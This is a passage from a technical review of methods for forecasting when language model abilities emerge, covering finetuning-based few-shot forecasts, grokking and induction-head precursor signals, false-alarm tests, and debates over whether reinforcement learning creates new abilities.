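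$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

In this formula, k, α and C are fitted constants, and C no longer stands for compute. The team substituted the second formula into the first and fitted all the constants at once to the finetuned models' scores. They then set D to the number of examples in the prompt, usually five to seven, to get the few-shot forecast. Their smallest finetuning sets often had a few hundred examples, so the forecast extrapolates to a D roughly fifty times smaller than the smallest in the data.

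The tests used OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models. The team finetuned six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Three of the benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. The fourth was CoLA, in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. The losses in this table are in nats:

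| Benchmark | Predicted loss at emergence | 90% interval | Actual loss at emergence | Longest successful lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the actual loss, which the team defined as success. Loss falls as models improve, so a predicted loss above the actual one means the forecast was too early. Three forecasts were too early, which is the safer error for a warning, and the CoLA forecast was too late.

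A tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous when the lead is this short. In Meta's LLaMA 2 series, the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models differ by that much in loss and by a factor of 2.6 in compute. The same drop in loss probably takes somewhat less compute for weaker models like OpenLLaMA, but a forecast could still be wrong by about as much as the whole lead on CoLA or CommonsenseQA and count as a success.

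The intervals were also too narrow. A 90% interval should miss one time in ten, but the actual point of emergence fell outside it on two of the four benchmarks, MMLU and CoLA. Intervals from a second method of estimating the uncertainty missed on the same two. Four benchmarks are too few to measure the true coverage.

### How fragile the lead is

To find the longest lead, Snell and colleagues removed the latest checkpoints one at a time and repeated the forecast. On two benchmarks, the error jumped when a single further checkpoint was removed. On MMLU, it was 0.076 nats without the last two checkpoints and 0.664 without the last three. On CommonsenseQA, removing just one raised it from 0.003 to 0.985. The GSM8K lead relies on the forecast with four checkpoints removed, which succeeded even though the forecast with three removed narrowly missed the 0.1 limit.

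The error also depended on which finetuning examples were used. The team drew two random samples at each data size. On CommonsenseQA, the error was 1.557 nats using only the first sample and 0.035 using only the second. The problem wasn't visible in the estimated uncertainty, since even the 5th percentile of the errors in the bad fit was 1.616 nats. Someone making a real forecast could repeat it with several samples and distrust the forecast if the results disagreed.

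The GSM8K forecast was also not quite a floor forecast, because it included the small model's last three checkpoints, which came after the point of emergence. The team identified that point after seeing the larger models' scores. The three checkpoints scored below 3%, and always guessing the most common answer in the training set would have scored 2.6%, so nobody could have recognised the ability at the time. Removing them gives the forecast that narrowly missed the limit, with an error of 0.110 nats.

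There is no evidence yet about false alarms. Snell's team chose benchmarks on which the larger models had already succeeded, so none of the four tests could produce a warning for an ability that never appeared. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* states that no early-warning study has reported lead times at a controlled false-alarm rate.

### Why not use a smoother score?

Snell and colleagues used finetuning rather than rely on the probability of the correct answer. They say that decision-makers often care about an all-or-nothing score, and that a smooth substitute can be hard to find. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a continuous score based on the models' log-probabilities also stayed flat before rising, as Du and colleagues had found on MMLU.

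The method still uses per-token likelihood, because the team measures the point of emergence in terms of pretraining loss. But the evidence that an ability is coming comes from changing the weights. Giving the models fewer examples in the prompt barely moved the point of emergence. Prefix tuning, which trains a few artificial inputs placed before the prompt and leaves the weights alone, also barely moved it. Even the most restricted form of LoRA, which limits how the weights can change, moved it about as far as full finetuning did.

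The team doesn't know why this happens. Finetuning might bring out something the model had already learned, or it might speed up a change that pretraining would have made later. In the first case, a weak model would contain information about a coming ability that doesn't show in its ordinary answers.

### A forecast nobody can check

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder task, the APPS programming benchmark, with LLaMA 2. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. After finetuning all three on different amounts of data, the researchers predicted that the ability would emerge at a loss about 0.15 nats lower than the largest model's. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion by one method of estimating uncertainty and 225 to 830 billion by another.

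Training a 325-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would take about 4.6 times the compute of the 70-billion one. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model that large, so the prediction remains untested. The conversion from loss to size also depends on a three-constant curve fitted to four losses read from a graph.

The APPS scores were low but not zero, and repeated sampling could have measured them more precisely. A forecast based on these low scores might therefore have worked too, and comparing it with the finetuning forecast would have been a useful check. The finetuning method also needs examples of the task, so it can only predict abilities that someone has thought to look for.

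### Opposite trends that cancel out

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for trends hidden in the flat part of the curve. They tested 56 models on MMLU and grouped the questions by difficulty. As models grew, their performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again, while on hard questions it fell before rising. The early trends roughly cancelled out, so average performance was flat at first.

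One of the hard questions is which way heat doesn't flow. Smaller models gave the correct option an average probability of 0.18, and gave 0.29 to an option that would have been correct without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned the physics but misses the negation does worse than one that guesses, so falling performance on such a question can be a sign of progress.

Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, fits one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only data from models below the point of emergence. It then averages the two curves and converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise in accuracy, while an S-curve fitted directly to accuracy missed it. The method also worked on arithmetic and Persian question answering.

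Wu and Lo chose the point of emergence by hand, after seeing where accuracy rose. A real forecaster wouldn't know that the largest available model was just below that point. They also fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy questions, a very flexible curve that can rise or fall sharply outside the range of the data. A fairer test would cut off the data at many different amounts of compute and check whether the method predicts a rise only when one is near.

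Other researchers have looked for simpler tasks at which models improve before they improve at the ability the researchers want to predict. Berti and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues that uses such proxy tasks. However, a proxy chosen because it correlated with past abilities may not work for a new one.

### The published leads

| Kind of forecast | Study | Lead in compute | Result |
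|---|---|---|---|
| Rising score | Llama 3 report | About 10,000 times | Close on one benchmark |
| Rising score | Bhagia and colleagues | 31 and 75 times the whole series of small models | Off by 4 points on average |
| Rising score | Gadre and colleagues | About 20 times all the fitted models combined | Accurate for the average of 17 benchmarks, often poor for single ones |
| Rising score | Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 times | Off by 2 points on average |
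| Rising or tiny score | GPT-4 report | Up to 1,000 times | Mostly accurate, without the 15 hardest problems |
| Tiny score | Schaeffer and colleagues | Up to about 100 times | Negative log pass rate off by about 10% |
| Tiny score | Hu and colleagues | About 2.5 times | Pass rate off by 6% on average |
| Floor | Snell and colleagues | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Within 0.1 nats of loss |
| Floor | Wu and Lo | None stated | Predicted a rise, with the threshold chosen by hand |

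These leads measure different things. Snell's team removed checkpoints until the forecast failed, so their leads are close to the longest the method can give. Hu's team predicted only the next model in their series, and their method might have worked further ahead. Even so, the longest leads come from forecasts that started with some measurable success.

### From compute to months

A lead in compute converts to calendar time as follows:

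$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln(\text{lead})}{\ln(\text{growth in compute per year})}$$

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI (updated November 2026). At that rate, a fourfold lead in compute corresponds to about 10 months of warning. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives 9 to 12 months. The 1.9-fold lead on CommonsenseQA corresponds to less than 5 months. An error of 0.1 nats, if it corresponds to a factor of 2.6 in compute, is equivalent to about 7 months.

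Slower growth in training compute would lengthen the warning. The leading companies have increased their compute faster than the world total has grown, partly by taking a larger share of that total, but Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production within a few years. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that rate, a fourfold lead would last 18 months. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI estimates that they will reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

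Better algorithms shorten the warning, because they let a developer reach the same loss with less compute. If they halved the compute needed each year, a fivefold yearly increase in compute would be equivalent to a tenfold one, and the fourfold lead would last about 7 months. Better data can also change the loss at which an ability emerges. Snell's team compared two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different text. With loss measured on the same web text, MMLU performance began to rise at a loss of 2.32 for the second version and 2.23 for the first. Forecasts from each version's small models correctly predicted which version would improve at the higher loss, but a forecast made only for the first version would have been too late for the second.

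Post-training, the training developers do after pretraining, also shortens the warning. Snell's forecasts are for models that have only seen a few examples in a prompt, and the method depends on the fact that finetuning makes an ability appear earlier. Finetuned on all of CoLA's training data, even the weakest checkpoint was past the point of emergence. Anyone with that data could have had the ability well before the date predicted by a perfectly accurate few-shot forecast.

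Epoch AI's index of model capabilities gives a rough idea of how much faster progress has become. At the frontier, it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A gain of about 5 points, which takes ten months at the slower rate, now takes a little over four.

Developers also increase compute in jumps. Suppose the next model uses ten times as much compute as the last, and points of emergence are spread evenly over the logarithm of compute. A fourfold lead would then give warning of about 60% of the abilities that emerge in the new model, while a 1.9-fold lead would give warning of only 28%. To forecast the rest, the developer would have to repeat the forecast on checkpoints of the new model while it trains.

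## How much warning is there within one training run?

In the most careful test so far, a signal inside small language models gave a median of 975 training steps of warning, about 15% of the training up to that point, before the models learned to copy repeated text. A threshold on the loss gave only 50 steps. Patel and colleagues extrapolated accuracy along a run of OLMo-3-7B, which predicts the final score but doesn't warn of an ability before it appears. Most research on these warnings studies two kinds of sudden learning, grokking and the formation of induction heads.

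### Grokking

A network groks when it fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables for operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. In one run, the network trained on half the table and answered those questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely moved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect. To emphasise how late generalisation can begin, the team left out weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero and usually makes generalisation happen sooner.

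The loss on the unseen half rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. Someone tracking the likelihood of correct answers to new questions would have seen it fall for most of the time before the network generalised. Training accuracy is no better a guide, because some networks memorise their data and never generalise. On one operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, networks failed on new questions even after training on 95% of the table.

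### Induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that copy earlier patterns. If a text contains "Marta Quist" and later "Marta" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Quist". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers. A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it. The induction head then attends to a position that came just after "Marta" and copies the token there.

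"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured how much a model gains from context by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. This gain was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens, reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed over the same stretch, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. The bump gave no warning because it coincided with the change, and few abilities affect enough tokens to produce one.

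One-layer models never formed induction heads, because the circuit needs two layers. When the team altered the design so that a head could read the previous token directly, one-layer models made the same gain, and deeper models made it earlier. This suggests that the previous-token step delays the circuit. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the circuit into five computations that form three parts, and attributes the sudden change to how those parts interact. A part that forms early could therefore serve as a warning.

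### Progress that the loss doesn't show

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, looked for early progress in networks learning whether an odd number of k particular input bits are 1, a kind of task on which the loss stays flat and then drops. For an idealised network with n input bits, the team proved that the share of the wait during which the error is at least 49% is

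$$1 - O\big((n/k)^{1-k/2}\big), \qquad k \ge 3$$

which approaches 100% as n grows.

None of a million runs succeeded almost immediately, as some would have if networks found the right bits by chance. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on the order of the training examples. Barak and colleagues explain that, from the start, the relevant bits affect the gradient slightly differently from the others, and training gradually amplifies the difference. They tracked the largest distance any weight had moved from its initial value, which grew steadily while the loss was flat. This distance also distinguished this learning from training on random labels.

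Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had a more specific measure. They worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. It represents each number as rotations around a circle at five "key" frequencies, combines the rotations and reads off the sum. The team then edited the outputs of earlier checkpoints in two ways:

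- For the restricted loss, they kept only the components at the key frequencies (and a constant), to see how well the new circuit could do by itself.
- For the excluded loss, they removed those components and measured the loss on the training data, to see how much the network still relied on memorising.

Training had three phases. The network memorised its data in the first 1,400 epochs. From then until epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped only in the third phase, as weight decay removed the memorised solution.

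Both measures are still likelihoods of correct answers, calculated after editing the output. They showed progress about 8,000 epochs before the ordinary test loss did, but only because the team already knew the key frequencies from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes how researchers usually analyse a completed mechanism first, then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the change will come.

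### Signals that don't need the circuit

Other researchers have looked for warnings that require no knowledge of the finished circuit. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, groups a network's internal representations of unseen questions by their correct answers and calculates

$$\text{ILDR} = \frac{\text{mean squared distance between group centres}}{\text{mean squared distance from each question to its group's centre}}$$

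The alarm goes off when this ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Across eight seeds, networks learning modular multiplication grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900, and the alarms came 500 to 1,300 steps earlier (950 on average). The rank correlation between alarm and grokking times, calculated from the published step numbers, is about 0.89.

The total size of the weights, another common signal, crossed its threshold about 450 steps too late on average. A smoothed version of the gradient ranged from 2,300 steps early to 6,500 steps late. But these comparisons may depend on the task, since in a single run on combining permutations, ILDR gave 14,800 steps of warning and weight size gave 12,600.

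Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures whether the order of training examples matters. From the same starting weights, Xu takes one training step on batch A and one on batch B, then repeats this in the opposite order and compares the resulting weights:

$$\text{defect} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert \eta g_B\rVert}$$

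Here θ stands for the weights, g for the gradients and η for the step size. The defect is zero if the order makes no difference, and it grows as the loss surface becomes more curved. On SCAN, a task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into lists of actions, 12 runs grokked, and the defect gave a warning beforehand in 11 of them.

These warnings came early but were often poor guides to when grokking would occur. At one learning rate, two seeds triggered the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu reports that lead time follows a power law in grokking time, with an R² of 0.99. However, lead time is grokking time minus the alarm step, so when alarms come very early, lead time nearly equals grokking time and the fit will be close even if the alarm has no predictive value.

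False alarms are a bigger worry. The alarm goes off only when the defect has reached both ten times its starting value and a fixed minimum level. In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold even in runs that didn't grok. All eight of Golwala's seeds grokked, so they can't show how often ILDR gives a false alarm.

*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) uses oscillations in the training loss early in a run to predict whether a network will grok at all. This is a likelihood signal, but it depends on fluctuations in the loss rather than smooth improvement.

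### Scoring warnings as forecasts

Gunner Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* judges a warning by its lead time, its error range and its false alarms. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their seed, on an artificial language. Each token in the language depends on the one before it, and some passages repeat at varying distances, so a model can't find the repeated text from its position alone.

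The ability being forecast was copying, which requires an induction head. Howe measured it by the copy advantage, which is how much better a model predicts a random sequence when it repeats. A model counted as having the ability once its copy advantage reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. An advantage of 2 nats makes a typical repeated token about seven times as likely. The models reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

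The main warning signal was the precursor, a previous-token head in the first layer. The alarm went off when the score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10. The results were:

| Signal | Rank correlation with time of emergence | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls below the best threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Previous-token head forms | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Copy advantage starts to rise | −0.03 | Not useful for timing |

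The loss ranked the runs as well as the precursor did, even though it gave hardly any warning, because a signal that detects each event as it happens will rank the events almost perfectly. Howe chose the threshold for the loss with hindsight, to favor it as much as possible, but in at least one run the loss still crossed the threshold 25 steps too late. The registered plan compared the signals by correlation alone, so the precursor did not beat the loss in the planned comparison. Howe reports this as a failed prediction and argues that studies should always give correlation and lead time together.

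The copy advantage result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that likelihood foreshadows ability. The copy advantage is a continuous difference in log-probability that directly measures the ability to copy. It rose gradually before the jump, but the timing of this early rise did not predict which runs would learn to copy first.

A network may represent something before it can use it in its output, so an internal signal can come earlier. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found this lag in language models for distinctions between two tokens, and the lag was longest early in training. Changing the output layer's learning rate also changed when a distinction appeared in the probabilities, although the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats.

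### How much does the precursor add?

A developer can get a rough date for induction heads before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the number of steps U to the batch size B (texts per training step) and context size C (tokens per text):

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps. With a batch of 512, it gives about 780 steps, though these contain nine times as many tokens. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this is partly because both counts include the batch and context sizes as factors.

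This formula gives the same forecast for runs that differ only in their seed. In Howe's 30 runs, a constant forecast at the middle of the range would have been wrong by up to 875 steps. After calibrating on half the runs, Howe used the precursor to give each of the other 15 a window 300 steps wide, and all 15 learned to copy within their windows. The precursor narrowed the forecast about sixfold, but only after most of the wait had passed. It might help more with abilities whose timing varies more between seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports such variation for some attention patterns in Pythia.

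### Runs in which the ability can't form

To count false alarms, Howe trained 15 more models that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on the same language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer. None triggered the alarm. In the ten without repetition, the previous-token score never exceeded 0.061.

Howe had expected the precursor to form in those ten models anyway. It didn't, because the next token in this language depends only on the current one, so without repetition a model gains nothing from looking further back. The precursor therefore gave no false alarms in these models, but they were an easy test.

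Howe therefore made a harder language in which the previous token also helps predict the next one, so a previous-token head was useful even in models that could not learn to copy. The precursor gave a false alarm on all 10 blocked runs, at steps 650 to 4,400. The early rise in copy advantage was also unreliable alone, giving brief false alarms in 2 of 10 runs.

A rule that required both signals at the same evaluation gave no false alarms on the 10 blocked runs. Among 10 runs that learned to copy, it ranked the times of emergence perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. So a likelihood measure can still help check an internal signal. It may do more in the harder language. If the precursor also forms early in successful runs there, the rule's timing must come mostly from the copy advantage, although none of it did in the simpler language.

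Across all the experiments, the appropriate rule gave no false alarms on 33 blocked runs, so the false-alarm rate for runs like these is below about 9% at 95% confidence. The rate can change completely when a circuit has another use, as the precursor's failure in the harder language shows.

Howe's 466 grokking runs gave further examples of signals that failed under testing:

- On image classifiers, a forecast combining several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning. It collapsed when Howe changed the training so that the size of the weights no longer tracked generalisation.
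- On modular arithmetic, no signal could keep false alarms to 5%, because some blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before they grokked.
- One signal that needed no correct answers gave 34,200 steps of warning in an early test. In a planned follow-up, it gave false alarms and turned out to detect mostly Howe's changes to the training.

### Blind tests and the 84% rule

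Howe then fixed the copying forecast before testing it on new runs. It predicted that a model would learn to copy 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. With wider models and less repetition in the text, the model learned to copy within this window in 10 of 10 runs. With a new artificial language, it did so in 9 of 10. Neither test produced a false alarm on its three blocked runs.

Other changes broke the fixed window. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times longer, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times longer. But the alarm still came at a similar fraction of the wait. Across 80 runs, the median was 84.3%, with a range from 74% to 90%. The forecast then becomes

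$$t_{\text{emergence}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

so an alarm at step 5,000 predicts emergence at about step 5,950.

Howe found this rule after looking at the data, so it needed a blind test of its own. In all 5 runs at a new learning rate, the ability emerged at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, inside the predicted range of 1.11 to 1.36. That range is wide enough to include all 80 earlier runs. For an alarm at step 5,000, it spans 1,250 steps, about four times the width of the original window. Nobody knows why the alarm comes near 84% of the way to emergence, or whether the same fraction holds for other abilities.

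If it did hold for larger models, the length of the warning would depend heavily on when an ability appears. According to Olsson and colleagues, induction heads form 1% to 2% of the way through training a large model. In a 90-day run, the warning would come three to seven hours before they form. For an ability that appeared on day 45, it would come about a week before. In both cases, the lead in compute is only 1.19 times, compared with 1.9 to 4.3 times for Snell's forecasts across model scales.

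### Public checkpoints

Howe also found that the precursor came first in five Pythia models (70 to 410 million parameters), which others had trained. At 1.07 billion training tokens, the previous-token score was already 0.37, while the copy advantage was only 0.022 nats. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the copy advantage had jumped to 9.7 nats.

In two generations of OLMo, the precursor also appeared before copying. At 8 billion tokens, the first had a previous-token score of 0.43 but a copy advantage of only 0.71 nats, which passed the 2-nat threshold by 12 billion. The second had the precursor at 1 billion tokens, when it couldn't copy at all, and could copy by the next checkpoint tested, at 21 billion. Aoyama and colleagues had left OLMo out of their study because they thought its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, was probably too late, but it was early enough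 by Howe's stricter threshold.

These checks support the order of events but can't test forecasts for single runs. All five Pythia models use the same batch and context size, and copying emerged in all five between the same two checkpoints, so a forecast that predicted the same training step for every model would have done just as well.

Repeated Pythia runs with different seeds would help only if their checkpoints were closer together. In Howe's own experiment, the point at which runs learned to copy varied by a factor of 1.31 across seeds. A spread that small could fit between Pythia's checkpoints at 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens.

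### What a forecaster has to know beforehand

The forecasts for single runs cover one ability, copying, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Copying is also an unusually favourable case, because researchers had already analysed its circuit and knew which component forms first. Nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that a developer would want warning of.

If a small model already has the ability, researchers could look for the precursor there and then watch for it in a larger run. This wouldn't work for an ability that first appears in the largest model, because there would be no finished circuit to study. The alternatives that don't need a circuit, such as ILDR, have not yet passed the kind of false-alarm test that ruled out several of Howe's own signals.

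Blocked runs are also an obstacle at large scale, because a developer rarely trains a frontier model twice and each full-size blocked run would cost about as much as the original. Howe argues that the same ways of blocking an ability would work at any size, and considers a library of blocked runs the most useful thing to carry over from these experiments.

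## Do these forecasts hold for reasoning-trained models and agents?

Likelihood forecasts work less well once developers train a model by reinforcement learning, let it reason at length before answering, or connect it to tools. A huge number of texts can then lead to a correct answer, and the same starting model can master a task or fail it completely depending on how developers train it next. Repeated sampling still helps forecast abilities that the starting model occasionally shows. The best-known forecasts for agents extrapolate the length of task that models can complete and don't use likelihood.

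### Many routes to one answer

If a model writes some reasoning z before its final answer, its chance of success is a sum over everything it might write:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(\text{correct answer} \mid z)$$

A reference solution covers a single term of this sum, and its share usually shrinks as the reasoning gets longer.

An evaluator could instead let the model write its own reasoning, measure the probability it then gives the correct final answer, and average over many samples. This estimates the sum without bias. But a long chain of reasoning usually determines the final answer, so most samples give a probability close to 0 or 1, and the method needs nearly as many samples as counting correct answers.

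The search results and error messages an agent sees also depend on what it does, so an expert's transcript may describe situations the agent would never reach.

### Training on tasks the model never solves

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model samples answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares a group of answers to the same problem. If every answer fails, they all score the same and the model has nothing to learn from the comparison. With 16 answers per group and a success rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one group in 625 contains a success.

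Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested whether a model could still learn such tasks. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on the Flash game Manufactoria, in which a player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model couldn't have seen solutions in it. In the HAS family, the program must accept tapes that contain a given colour pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open 4-billion-parameter model, made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems and solved none. That rules out an average success rate above about 1 in 4,000, but the rate could still be 1 in 10,000.

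Training made no progress when the team rewarded only programs that passed every test case. The team then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. Partial credit rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Continuing from that point, the team went back to rewarding only full success. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%. At the speed the team reports, those 450 steps took about 32 hours.

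Partial credit rose well before the ability appeared, but it was already flat during the long wait before the jump, so it couldn't have been used to predict when the jump would come. It also rose modestly on a harder family, PREPEND, where the model never produced a complete solution. The rare full successes distinguished the two families better than partial credit did.

A simple calculation suggests why the wait is so long and the climb so short. Suppose each success raises the log-odds of further success by a fixed amount. Successes arrive in proportion to the success rate p, so while p is small,

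$$\frac{dp}{dt} = c\,p^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p(t)} = \frac{1}{p_0} - ct$$

where $p_0$ is the starting rate and c sets the speed of learning. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the rate is only 1 in 5,000 halfway through the wait and 1 in 1,000 after nine-tenths of it. It reaches 1% when 99% of the wait is over. Log-probability accelerates too, so switching to a continuous score wouldn't straighten the curve. But 1/p falls in a straight line, and an evaluator who could measure very small success rates might extrapolate it. That would need testing, because the first few successes arrive by luck and progress on one problem can help with others.

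In another DELTA experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced partial credit with easier puzzles. After the same basic training, some models practised on a puzzle family called REGEX and others on COMPR, which is about as difficult. The models that practised on REGEX went on to master HAS, while the others stayed at low pass rates. Like HAS, REGEX involves matching colour patterns, whereas COMPR treats colours as binary digits. Both groups began from the same starting model, so even perfect measurements of its likelihoods could not have been used to predict which outcome would occur without knowledge of the planned training.

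The jumps occur in more than one model and task. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model also learned HAS suddenly. When Qwen learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200, without a warm-up. Qwen could already solve a few of those problems, so a jump doesn't require a starting success rate of zero.

### Uncertainty at the start of a failed answer

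A failed answer might still contain a warning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for one in the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 maths problems for ten steps, with eight attempts per problem at each step. For each failed attempt, they calculated

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of } e^{H_t} \text{ over the first 20\% of tokens}}{\text{mean of } e^{H_t} \text{ over all tokens}}$$

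where $H_t$ is the entropy at token t, calculated from the 20 most probable options. Failures on problems that the model soon solved tended to have a higher d. On the other problems, the model settled on one line of attack sooner. This signal needs no reference solution, which makes it attractive for long reasoning.

Much of what it predicts may be sampling luck, however. The team counts a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. A problem with a steady 1% success rate passes that test 47% of the time, so it can seem to switch between solved and unsolved even though its success rate hasn't changed. The team also compares two continuations of training, and the one they call good, which had the higher values of d, made a smaller net gain than the bad one. In the good continuation, about 120 problems became solved and 116 became unsolved, a net gain of 4. In the bad one, about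 118 became solved and 103 became unsolved, a net gain of 15.

Zhu and colleagues also used the signal to decide how strongly to penalise each failure when every attempt in a group failed. This raised pass@256 by 10 points on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, and by 6.6 points on the 2025 AIME. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gains amount to three more problems solved in 2024 and two more in 2025.

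### New abilities or more frequent ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. The answer matters for forecasting because sampling the model before this training can reveal an ability it already shows at a low rate.

The sceptical case rests mainly on comparisons of pass@k. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models beat their base models with one attempt per problem, but that the base models catch up or overtake them with hundreds of attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but solved after training. Before that training, the model could solve all 29 when given 64 random samples per problem. Its average success rate on them was 23.5%,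 so forecasting these gains would have been easy.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof by Davis and Recht that a common family of algorithms can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats training as reweighting strategies that the base model already has. If each strategy specialises in its own problems, any update that raises single-attempt success must lower success on some problem. Liu concludes that reinforcement can't expand the range of problems a model can solve, but the paper's assumptions almost guarantee this conclusion, since reweighting a fixed list of strategies can't add new ones.

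The strongest opposing evidence comes from DELTA, where success rose from zero in 128 attempts to nearly 100%. This doesn't contradict Davis and Recht, because partial credit let the model learn before it could solve a whole problem.

Several studies of agents also report gains that extra sampling doesn't erase. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, under three different training algorithms. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. But sixteen attempts are too few to show whether training let the agent solve new problems. If training raised the success rate on every problem from 5% to 50%, the trained agent would succeed 75% of the time with two attempts and the base model only 56% with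 sixteen, even though the base model could already solve every problem.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used 64 attempts and compared two ways of training on the same 200 problems. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The results, out of 100 test questions of each kind, were:

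| Questions | Base model solved | After reinforcement learning | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no tools | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai's team calls the last row a genuine expansion of ability. But a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance 22% of the time, and the maths row shows that a few questions can switch between solved and unsolved even when the total stays the same. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, because the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine sequential questions that a model trained to imitate expert searches couldn't, and missed only one that the imitation-trained model solved.

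Pass@k plots pose a statistical problem for the sceptics too. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) points out that separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross, because neighbouring points reuse the same samples. It recommends testing the difference between the two models on the same problems.

Part of the dispute is about how low a success rate sampling can detect. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so "the base model can't solve it" means that nobody sampled enough answers to see a success. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts and one that succeeds once in a billion both have the ability in this sense, but sampling can give a practical warning only in the first case.

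### Splitting an agent's task into parts

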